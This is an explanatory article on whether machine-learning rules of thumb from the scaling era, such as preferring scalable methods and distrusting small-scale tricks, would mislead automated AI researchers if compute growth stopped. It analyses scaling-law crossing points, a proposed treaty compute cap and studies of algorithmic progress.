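# Scaling-era rules of thumb that could mislead automated AI researchers if compute stopped growing

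## What are the scaling-era rules, and what would a compute plateau change?

Scaling-era rules are rules of thumb that machine-learning researchers adopted while compute, the amount of calculation used to train or test AI models, was growing severalfold each year. They concern which methods to pursue, which results to distrust, and how to tune a large model with little compute. Researchers have spread them through papers, blog posts and code, and today's AI systems learn from all three. AI companies now want to turn these systems into automated AI researchers, which propose, run and interpret machine-learning experiments with little human direction. Compute is still growing, but if it stopped, some of the rules might become bad advice, and a system that had learned them in training might keep following them.

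### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a body of data. The training loss measures how poorly the outputs fit that data. A language model's loss is high when it gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next.

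Loss tends to fall as compute rises, and it does so fairly regularly. Palazzolo, in *What Could Stop AI Scaling?*, gives the plain version: the more computing power and data a developer uses in training, the better the model performs. A scaling law turns this into a formula fitted to past runs. One common form is

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where C is compute, L is the loss, E is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α are constants that depend on the method and the data. Suppose α is 0.05 (a value picked for illustration). Ten times more compute then multiplies the part above the floor by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so each tenfold increase removes about 11 percent of what was left. That is a small gain for a large bill, and the next one costs ten times as much again. With C fixed, the only way left to lower the loss is to change E, A or α, in other words to find a better method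 or better data.

Before a training run starts, researchers have to choose hyperparameters such as the learning rate (how large each adjustment to the model is) and the batch size (how many examples go into each adjustment). A bad choice can waste an expensive run.

### Sutton's argument and its premise

The best-known statement of the scaling-era outlook is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin.

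His cases come from four fields. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to give their programs an understanding of the game, but the system that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, with search plus learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defense research agency, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision moved from hand-designed features such as edges to neural networks that keep only a few general assumptions about images.

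In Sutton's account, AI researchers repeatedly build human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first and is satisfying to them. Later the approach stalls and even gets in the way, and the breakthrough comes from someone who scaled up search or learning. He attributes this pattern to a generalized form of Moore's law, the "continued exponentially falling cost per unit of computation". Most AI research, he writes, has proceeded as if the available compute were constant, in which case using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. But far more compute becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project.

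So Sutton himself states the condition his advice depends on. He does not say what a researcher should do if that condition failed, and in 2019 he had no particular reason to.

Part of Sutton's argument does not depend on the falling cost of computation. He holds that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, too complex for anyone to write down by hand, and if so, that is true at any level of compute. He also says that hand-built knowledge complicates a method and makes it less suited to exploiting more computation, but this is a drawback mainly for someone who expects to have more. His point that effort spent on hand-built knowledge is effort not spent on general methods, and vice versa, still holds under a plateau, but it no longer favors either side. His historical cases cannot separate these considerations, because compute was growing throughout all of them. They show that general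 methods win when compute grows, but not how much of their success is due to that growth.

### The three rules

Three rules of thumb are at issue here. Each tells a researcher to do something fairly specific:

- Prefer simple methods that scale. Faced with two methods, the researcher picks the one that keeps improving as compute grows, even if the other is ahead at the sizes she can test today.
- Distrust clever tricks. When a hand-designed addition (a special filter for the training data, say, or an architecture with knowledge of the task built in) helps in a small experiment, the researcher assumes that the gain will shrink or vanish in a large run, and wants evidence at scale before she adopts it.
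- Trust hyperparameter transfer. The researcher searches for good settings on a small, cheap model and carries them by a formula to the large one, which she never tunes directly.

The first two rules follow more or less directly from Sutton's essay. Hyperparameter transfer arose because hardly anyone can afford to train the largest model twenty times to test twenty learning rates.

The rules all involve a gap between the target scale, which is the size and length of the training run a decision is meant for, and the smaller scale at which researchers can gather evidence. In the scaling era the target scale kept rising, so the evidence nearly always came from runs that were too small. If two methods had a crossing point, an amount of compute at which the better of the two changes, a lab could expect to pass it before long. If growth stopped, labs could no longer expect this. Whether the gap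 would also close depends on what exactly stopped growing.

### Three kinds of plateau

A compute plateau is a lasting halt in the growth of available compute, and there are at least three quantities that could halt.

Compute could plateau in three ways. The largest training run could stop growing because a rule or a practical limit keeps anyone from training a model with more than a fixed number of FLOP, even if the world's stock of chips keeps growing. Total research compute, meaning everything a lab (or the whole field) uses for experiments, tuning and final training runs, could also stay flat. A larger run would then still be possible, but it would have to displace other work. Finally, the price per operation could stop falling, so researchers could buy more compute only by spending more money.

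For example, a lab with a fixed budget of 10^26 FLOP a year could do 100,000 small experiments at 10^21 FLOP each, 100 full-size runs at the target scale of 10^24 FLOP, or some mixture.

Suppose the largest run is capped at 10^24 FLOP but chips keep improving. Chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI. After five years at that rate, the same budget buys 3.7 times as much compute, enough for 370,000 small experiments or 370 full-size runs. The lab can then test many ideas at full size that it once had to judge from small runs, even though the largest run has not grown.

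If total research compute stays flat, the lab still has enough for 100,000 small experiments five years later, and each full-size run takes the place of a thousand of them. If instead the price per operation stays flat, the lab has compute for more small experiments only if it raises its budget, and it could spend the increase on one enormous run.

The size of the largest model is a poor measure of how much research compute there is. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but the total used to develop it was probably higher once experiments are counted. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Final runs seem to use less than half of research-and-development compute in general. Epoch AI found this at all three companies it could check, including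 the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, though three companies is a small sample.

Sutton's premise, read literally, is that the price of computation keeps falling, but recent growth in compute owes more to spending. In the Epoch analysis, capital expenditure at the largest cloud companies rises by about 70 percent a year and chips improve by 30 percent, which together multiply compute by about 2.2 each year. The price of computation could therefore keep falling while compute growth slowed to a fraction of its present rate. If the largest training run were capped, the price could keep falling without affecting that run's size.

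### Where compute stands now

None of the three plateaus has arrived. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the rate was roughly 6 times a year. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

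The figure describes new chips. The installed stock grows as long as sales outpace retirements, and it would keep rising for years even if sales went flat tomorrow. A November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts one-year growth in compute capacity at 2.6 times.

The pace is faster at the leading companies. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's is growing 3x a year. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used in a single training run for frontier language models has grown roughly 5x a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4x to 6x. The largest run it lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Companies publish little about their newest models, so one may well have exceeded that figure without disclosing it.

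The training pauses of 2026 were not a compute plateau. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had stopped some reinforcement-learning training of its latest models for two weeks that summer. Later in September it paused training of its most capable models, the Associated Press reported. Both times, OpenAI held back particular runs for safety reasons and said it meant to resume. It kept its chips, and the industry kept buying more. Epoch estimates that the computing power of the AI chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of the year. A plateau would give a researcher reason to revise her estimate of how much compute she will have in three years, but a pause like these does not.

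### What could end the growth

The nearest limit is probably money. The leading labs have grown faster than the industry partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't continue indefinitely. In a simple example from Epoch AI's analysis of frontier labs, the top two labs hold 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own every year, while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total. To sustain fourfold yearly growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers that feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

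There are already signs of strain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The hourly price of renting a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work, rose by about 30 percent in 2026 because demand exceeded supply. This shows that better chips do not guarantee cheaper compute for the people who rent it, though a price rise over a few months is far from a lasting halt in compute growth.

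If only spending stopped growing, compute would grow more slowly rather than plateau. With chips improving 30 percent a year, a fixed budget would buy twice as much compute after about two years and eight months.

Limits on physical supply could also stop compute from growing. In 2025 the bottlenecks in AI chip production were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Power is another constraint. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state. But these limits look some way off. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a network of US data centers could draw enough power for training runs of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP, if the sites were connected well enough. That is 40 to 4,000 times the size of Grok 4's run.

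Larger expansions of compute also take longer. According to Epoch AI, a lab can rent $30 million worth of GPUs almost at once, whereas a very large data center or power plant, at $10 billion to $30 billion, takes two to three years. Training runs also cannot keep getting longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training times, and expects them to reach an economic limit of around nine months by about 2027 (90 percent interval 2025 to 2029). Developers could compensate by using more chips at once.

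Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers these constraints together and concludes that exponential growth will likely continue to 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a departure from the trend. A plateau, rather than a slowdown, would require a severe version of one of these. Regulation is the only one for which someone has specified the exact level at which growth would stop.

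### A treaty cap at 10^24 FLOP

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered draft text for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The most detailed proposal for such a cap is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which holds that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably lead to human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the agreement.

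Their draft regulates training runs by how much compute they use. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, though the coalition's technical body may exempt uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must hand over its code, its data and a compute estimate before it starts, and needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. It may use only techniques from an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models.

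The cap would be below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, and Grok 4's training run used about 500 times as much compute as the cap would allow. So that the cap could be enforced, owners would have to move any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

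Chip production, however, could continue. The coalition could limit yearly output to a level that replaces old chips and allows modest expansion. On hardware, then, the draft describes a cap on the largest training run, but total research compute could still grow slowly, and small experiments under 10^22 FLOP could become steadily cheaper.

The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, what takes 10^24 FLOP today could be done in five years with 4 × 10^21, in the range that nobody monitors. They therefore want to ban research that advances general AI capabilities, though they admit that such bans are normally a bad idea. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and concludes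 that governments would have to lower the threshold if dangerous models became trainable below it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the threefold figure is too high for a world with capped runs, because much of the past progress needed growing compute.

The ban in the full agreement would leave automated AI researchers little work they could legally do on general-purpose models. Existing models could still run, but Barnett counts any system that can substantially speed up AI development as dangerous, and governments would have to monitor the use of dangerous systems. The scaling-era rules could do the most damage under a looser version, in which the cap holds and research continues. No government has adopted either version, and Scher and colleagues themselves say that the political will is missing.

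## How does the value of an idea depend on future compute?

Here, a plateau means a cap on the largest training run, unless otherwise stated. A lab that continued research during a plateau would still have to choose a method for each training run. Some methods would work best at the size it can train now and others only at sizes it may never reach, so the best choice would depend on which size the lab plans for.

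### Performance now and returns later

Suppose two methods train on the same data and their scaling laws share the same floor. They then differ only in the reducible loss, the part above the floor, which has the form

reducible loss = a · C^(−α)

If C is measured in multiples of today's budget, C = 1 is the largest run the lab can do now and C = 10 is a run ten times that size. At C = 1 the power term equals 1, so a is the method's reducible loss today. The larger the exponent α, the faster the loss falls as compute grows.

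Call the scalable method S and the clever trick T. The trick is ahead today (a_T is smaller than a_S), but S gains more from each increase in compute (α_S is larger than α_T). The two methods do equally well when

a_S · C^(−α_S) = a_T · C^(−α_T)

Multiplying both sides by C^(α_S) and dividing by a_T gives C^(α_S − α_T) = a_S/a_T, so the crossing point is

C* = (a_S/a_T)^(1/(α_S − α_T))

The ratio in the first bracket is the trick's lead today. The gap between the exponents is usually small, so one divided by it is large, and even a lead of a few percent can take an enormous increase in compute to erase.

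Losses are hard to interpret, so researchers often convert them into compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, did this for improvements that developers add after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. They take the performance that the improved method reaches with compute C, estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match it, and call C′/C the compute-equivalent gain. They calculated each gain at a single scale. With S as the old method and T as the new one, the gain at any scale is

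CEG(C) = (a_S/a_T)^(1/α_S) · C^(α_T/α_S − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the second factor is 1 and the trick is worth the same multiple of compute at every budget, so a plateau doesn't affect the choice. If they differ, the trick is a scale-dependent advance, meaning its compute-equivalent gain changes with compute. The rule "distrust clever tricks" therefore rests on a guess that α_T is smaller than α_S and a forecast that the lab will soon train beyond C*. A plateau would make the forecast wrong even if the guess were right.

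### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. The scalable method has a reducible loss of 1.00 · C^(−0.06) and the trick has 0.95 · C^(−0.05).

| Compute (today = 1) | Loss of S | Loss of T | Compute-equivalent gain of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 2.35 |
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.847 | 1.60 |
| 100 | 0.759 | 0.755 | 1.09 |
| 169 | 0.735 | 0.735 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.661 | 0.673 | 0.74 |

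The trick's 5 percent lower loss is a large advantage at today's budget. The scalable method, S, would need 2.35 times as much compute to match it, because even ten times more compute cuts the loss of S by only about 13 percent. The lead shrinks as C grows, and the curves cross near C = 169. At C = 1,000, a lab still using the trick would do no better than one using S with 744 units of compute.

(The 2.35 follows the convention of Davidson and colleagues, in which C is the compute of the run with the new method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, also treat the gain as a function of compute, but for them C is the old method's compute. Their convention gives 2.79 at C = 1. The two agree on where the crossing is.)

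At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates for frontier training runs, a lab would reach C = 169 in about 3.2 years, or 2.9 to 3.7 years across the confidence interval. At the 2.5-fold yearly growth of new chip sales, it would take about 5.6 years. If compute stayed at today's level, C would never reach 169. If compute grew fivefold a year for two more years and then stopped growing permanently, C would stay at 25 and the trick would remain worth about 1.37 times the compute.

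A plateau in total research compute gives nearly the same answer. The lab in the earlier example has 10^26 FLOP a year and trains its models with 10^24. Even if it ran no experiments and used the whole year's compute for one training run, it would reach C = 100, where the trick is still slightly ahead.

Measured gains change with model size. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters with and without several improvements. A bundle of three changes (to how the network normalizes its internal numbers, encodes word order and uses the chip's memory) had a gain of 3.48 on the smaller model and 1.80 on the larger. The gain from sparse attention, which lets the model compare each word with only some of the earlier ones, rose from 0.515 to 0.964. Two sizes and short training runs can't establish a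 trend. But Sanderson and colleagues classify the three bundled changes as independent of compute because they helped at both sizes, even though the bundle's measured gain fell by almost half.

### When nobody knows whether growth will stop

Sutton's advice assumes that compute keeps growing, and the example so far has assumed that the lab knows whether it will. Suppose instead that the lab has to commit today to a method for a run 4.3 years from now. If fivefold growth continues, that run will be at C = 1,000. If growth halts at once, it will be at C = 1. The trick is better by 0.050 in the second case and worse by 0.012 in the first. With p as the probability of the halt, the trick has the lower expected loss when

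p · 0.050 > (1 − p) · 0.012

which holds once p exceeds about 19 percent. So a lab that considers a plateau unlikely could still be right to pick the trick, because the possible gain is about four times the possible shortfall.

The threshold depends on what the lab is trying to maximize. If it maximizes the average logarithm of the compute-equivalent gain, the threshold is about 26 percent. If it cares five times as much about the result at C = 1,000, perhaps because a better model at that scale would earn far more money, the threshold rises to about 54 percent.

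Labs seldom have to commit so far ahead, and when they don't, the compute needed to switch matters more than the forecast. If switching takes no compute, the lab can use the trick now and drop it at the crossing. That is the best policy whether growth continues or stops, so the lab doesn't need to estimate p. If switching takes a lot of compute, the lab can calculate how much is worth using. At C = 1,000, S needs 744 units to match what the trick achieves with 1,000, so switching for a single run is worthwhile if it takes less than about 256 units, roughly a quarter of the run's compute. If one switch serves several runs, it can take more compute and still be worthwhile.

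Some tricks are much easier to drop than others. Researchers have measured the compute level at which a filter for training data stops helping, and a lab can leave that filter out of its next run. An architecture with built-in knowledge of the task would probably be harder to abandon, since the lab would have to rewrite code and tune the new design from scratch.

The forecast matters again when a lab decides what to develop, because the lab can switch to S only if S exists. If S takes two years to develop and the crossing is 3.2 years away, work has to begin within about 14 months. Under a plateau, the same work would have no benefit. The probability of a plateau therefore matters more for deciding what research to fund than for choosing among finished methods.

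A plateau might also end. Suppose compute grows fivefold for two years, stands still for five, and then resumes its old pace. The lab would reach the crossing after about 8.2 years instead of 3.2. If it expected to replace both methods within five years, it could treat the halt as permanent.

### Ideas that pay only at a scale nobody reaches

A lab that kept its scaling-era habits through a plateau could turn down a trick worth 2.35 times its compute and go on funding ideas that would help only with more compute than the cap allows. Funding such ideas is reasonable while compute is growing. Forethought points out that an improvement worth 3 times the compute today might be worth 100 times if a lab applied it later, in larger runs. Under a cap, it would still be worth 3 times, and an idea that does worse than the existing method would continue to do worse.

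Measurements of diffusion language models illustrate how an idea's value could depend on future compute. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict each word from the words before it. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden words from the text on both sides. Earlier work found that when models see each piece of text only once, diffusion needs up to 16 times as much compute as autoregressive training to reach the same loss.

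Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, asked what happens when the supply of text is limited and a model has to reread it. They trained 100 models of each kind on datasets of 25 to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), for up to 800 passes. On 100 million tokens the autoregressive models were well ahead after a single pass, but they reached their best loss, 3.71, after 50 passes and then began to overfit, which means that they fitted the training text ever more closely while getting worse on new text. The diffusion models kept improving and reached 3.55 after 500 passes. From these runs Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted a formula for the crossing point,

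C_crit ≈ 192 · U^2.174

where C_crit is in FLOP and U is the number of distinct tokens available. For 100 million tokens it comes to about 5 × 10^19 FLOP. With ten times as much text, the crossing is about 150 times further away. Their advice to practitioners is to use autoregressive models when compute is the constraint and diffusion models when data is.

A treaty cap at 10^24 FLOP would change which developers should invest in diffusion models. Solving the formula for U shows that, with about 10 billion distinct tokens, diffusion only starts to beat autoregressive models at the cap. A developer with more text than that would do better with an autoregressive model in every run the cap allows. For a run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is about 170 billion tokens. Both thresholds are large extrapolations, because Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted the formula to at most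 100 million tokens and tested it on only one larger set, of 500 million. If the formula holds even roughly, though, a developer with 50 billion tokens should invest in diffusion when runs as large as Grok 4's are possible, but not under the cap.

A cap would also make claims about larger scales impossible to check. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute hinder the discovery of scale-dependent advances as well as their use, because such an advance may look modest or even harmful in small runs. Sanderson and colleagues advise researchers not to dismiss an idea on small-scale results alone if they expect its benefits to depend on compute. That advice is sensible when larger runs are coming, but without them, an idea's supporters can go on claiming that it would win just above the cap. Some spending on these ideas could still be worthwhile in case the cap is lifted, but the amount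 should depend on how likely that is.

### How far to trust a crossing point

The exponents in the invented example are exact, but real ones are fitted to noisy data, and a small error can move the crossing a long way. If α_S were 0.065 instead of 0.060, the crossing would move from C = 169 to C = 31. If it were 0.055, the crossing would move to about C = 28,500, which would take 6.4 years to reach if compute grew fivefold a year and 11.2 years if it grew 2.5-fold. At 0.050 there would be no crossing. Errors in today's loss matter too. With α_S at 0.060, if the trick's loss at C = 1 were 0.94 instead of 0.95, the crossing would move to about C = 490.

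Few labs could measure exponents that well. Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs, an older type of network, with Transformers, the type behind most current language models. Their 95 percent intervals are unusually narrow, at most ±0.001 on each exponent. Even an error of that size in α_S would put the crossing in the example anywhere from 106 to 299. Gundlach and colleagues expect larger errors from the choice of hyperparameters, the assumed floor and the data. They measured an exponent of 0.093 for Transformers, while the earlier studies they cite found values from 0.092 to 0.154, partly because those studies used different data.

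Gundlach and colleagues estimated, from a long extrapolation, that algorithms became 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction and held the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they instead held the coefficient a fixed, with C measured in single FLOP, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. In that version, changing the exponent also changes the predicted loss at scales where they had measurements. Measuring C in multiples of today's budget avoids this, because a is then a loss that the lab can observe.

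According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), uncertainty about the exponent generally widens a loss forecast in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the test runs. Uncertainty about the floor widens it further. The curve may also have the wrong shape, because *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) finds that learning curves at finite budgets depart from a pure power law.

Whether two fitted curves cross can depend entirely on their floors, the levels at which they flatten out. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of the Transformer, one that normalizes its internal numbers before each processing step (pre-norm) and one that does so afterwards (post-norm). Pre-norm did better at the sizes they tested, up to 134 million parameters. When they fitted a separate floor for each version, the curves crossed beyond that range and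 post-norm came out ahead, but with a shared floor pre-norm stayed ahead. Their estimates of the floor varied widely from one sample of runs to the next, so they put more trust in the comparison close to the sizes they tested, and recommend pre-norm.

Misestimating the crossing point does less harm than these ranges suggest, because the two methods perform almost equally well near it. In the invented example, their losses differ by less than 1 percent from C = 62 to C = 457. A compute plateau also removes much of the problem, because a lab that can't train beyond C = 1 can try both methods at or near that size without knowing the exponents.

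A lower loss is still only a proxy for a more useful model. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding that models with the same loss have similar abilities as long as they were trained on the same data, and it held for the few tasks they checked. Loss is not a reliable way to compare models trained on different data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) notes that easier text gives a lower loss whatever its quality, so the study compares datasets by predicted benchmark scores instead. It uses more than 500 trained models and attaches an uncertainty estimate to each comparison.

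A gain on one benchmark may not carry over to other tasks. For InstructGPT, a method that trains a model on human demonstrations and preferences, Davidson and colleagues put the compute-equivalent gain above 3,900 for following instructions, but found no gain on many other language benchmarks. They warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark is not necessarily as useful overall as five times the training compute. The measure also leaves out the compute needed to run the model. Generating 100 solutions to a math problem and submitting the one that a second model rates highest had a gain of more than 26, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce. If total compute stopped growing, a lab would have to take the extra compute from its other work.

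## Did past advances depend on growing compute?

The scaling-era rules were good advice for their time if the methods that mattered most became more valuable as compute grew. For language models, the best evidence on this comes from a study of small models by Gundlach and colleagues. They tried to explain a result from Ho and colleagues (2024), who compared hundreds of language models and estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. It was unclear which inventions accounted for this surprisingly large reduction.

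### Small gains that overlap

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that swap one component of a model for an alternative and measure how much compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. On a small Transformer, they varied the activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input), the encoding of word order, the normalization of internal numbers, the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). The learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. Newer activation functions and word-order encodings helped a little. Changes to normalization and the optimizer helped more, but each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

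The gains also overlapped. The study's modern Transformer differs from its "Retro" Transformer, a reconstruction of an early one, in four of these components. Multiplying the four separate gains gives 3.55, but together the changes saved only a factor of 1.33. When the move from LSTMs to Transformers is included, the product is 21.7 and the measured gain is 7.9. A lab that tested its ideas one at a time and multiplied the results would overestimate its progress, whether or not compute stopped growing.

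For some inventions, the gains are other researchers' estimates: a factor of about 1.68 for tokenizers, which cut text into tokens, at most 3 for better selection of training data, and 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network on each token. Even with these included, the total gain at small scale is below 100, which leaves a factor of more than 200 unaccounted for.

The ablations only partly support the rule "distrust clever tricks". Most of the tricks gave small gains, but those gains didn't shrink as models grew. The modern and Retro Transformers had nearly the same scaling exponent across models of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. If that holds at larger sizes, a plateau in compute wouldn't change the value of the tricks.

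### The Transformer's growing lead

Most of the missing factor seems to come from the Transformer, because its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. To measure this, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of various sizes on web text, tuning the learning rates of both with equal effort. The LSTMs had up to 20.5 million parameters and only one layer, because one did better than two at both the smallest and the largest size. The researchers subtracted an assumed loss floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results from 10^16 FLOP upward.

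Reducible loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. Ten times as much compute cuts the LSTM's reducible loss by about 14 percent and the Transformer's by about 19 percent. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. At the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, the estimated gap was about 77 times.

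Other estimates are similar. Ho and colleagues credited the Transformer with a factor of 60, and Sanderson and colleagues estimated 20 to 50 from the translation results in the original Transformer paper. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that Transformers also scale more steeply than LSTMs in speech modeling. However, several studies of other architectures and optimizers found little difference in scaling exponents, so the Transformer may be unusual.

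A researcher in 2017 who preferred methods that scale would have been right to choose the Transformer, and the choice would have looked better every year. But in these experiments the Transformer was already several times more efficient than the LSTM at the smallest scales, so a lab that expected compute to stop growing should have chosen it too. Preferring methods that scale would have changed the decision only where the LSTM was ahead at small scales, as Droppo and Elibol found for speech models.

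### Kaplan's rule and Chinchilla's

The other large advance that depended on scale was a correction to the formula for dividing compute between model size and training text. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a lab with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) advised putting most of any increase into the model. With ten times as much compute, a lab following their advice would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who introduced the Chinchilla model, found that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each.

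Later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of his models. He had also left the parameters that represent individual tokens out of his count of model size, and had used the same warm-up period (the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises) for every run. His rule extrapolated from small models to large ones, and following it did more harm as compute grew.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much developers gained by switching from Kaplan's rule for sizing models to Chinchilla's. They took Chinchilla's loss formula as correct and used it to work out the loss of a model sized by Kaplan's rule. They estimated that switching gave a gain of only 1.07 times for a run of 10^18 FLOP, 3.4 times at 10^22 and about 18 times at 10^24. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, labs would have lost almost nothing by keeping Kaplan's rule. The calculation assumes that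 developers followed Kaplan until 2022 and Chinchilla afterward, but for many models it is unclear whether they did.

### Progress with compute held fixed

In the latest version of the paper, all the advances together come to the factor of 3,360 mentioned earlier. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers sized by Kaplan's rule contributes a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla correction a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that steady growth in compute, about 4.1-fold a year for notable models, may explain much of what looked like a steady flow of inventions. The same few inventions gave larger gains each year because labs used them in larger runs.

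Forethought used this work to estimate how much algorithms would have improved if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, as they would under a very low cap on the largest run. Algorithms became about 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but would have become only about 155 times more efficient at a constant 10^18 FLOP. That is roughly half as many doublings, so efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7.

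These figures, including the 21,400, come from the paper's first version and are less certain than they look. In a comparison with hardware, that version also gives only about 20-fold progress at 10^18 FLOP, far below 155. The totals have since changed. The latest total for the period to 2023 is 3,360, about half the 6,930 given in both the first version and the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

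The latest version allows a rough check of the figure of 155. In 2017 the largest runs on its trend line used about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. At that scale, switching from an LSTM to the modern Transformer was equivalent to using about 77 times as much compute. The assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models raises this to 154, and the Chinchilla correction adds almost nothing. So 155 is plausible, but it should be compared with 3,360, the figure for the years to 2023. On that comparison, growth in compute multiplied the gain by about 22, whereas Forethought's figures, which run to 2025, imply about 138.

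Nearly all the progress at fixed compute came from the Transformer itself. The study estimates that the four newer components added a factor of 1.33 and mixture-of-experts models a factor of 2. Together, that is a factor of about 2.7 in six years, or one doubling about every four years. Including the estimates for tokenizers and data could raise the total to about 13, but only if all the gains multiplied, and the ablations suggest that they wouldn't. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that core learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer, have improved by perhaps a factor of 10 since 2018, but it relies heavily on the same paper.

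### Doubts about the estimate

The factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models is probably too low, and it probably isn't constant. Forethought cites two scaling studies of such models, one estimating a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other a gain of 20 at 10^20. In both, the gain keeps rising with compute. The estimates differ too much for either to be reliable. But if the gain in 2023 was 7 rather than 2, the total rises to nearly 12,000, and scale-dependent advances make up about 97 percent of it on a logarithmic scale instead of 88. Past progress would then have depended on growing compute even more than the paper claims.

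The rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Suppose a lab trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, each time with more compute. In the first version of the paper, its gain over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, while its gain over an ordinary Transformer is assumed to stay at a factor of 2. The comparison with an ordinary Transformer is more useful for predicting the effects of a compute plateau, because no lab today is deciding whether to replace its LSTMs. However, that prediction depends heavily on the assumption of a constant factor. If the gain over an ordinary Transformer actually increases with scale, it would stop growing under a plateau.

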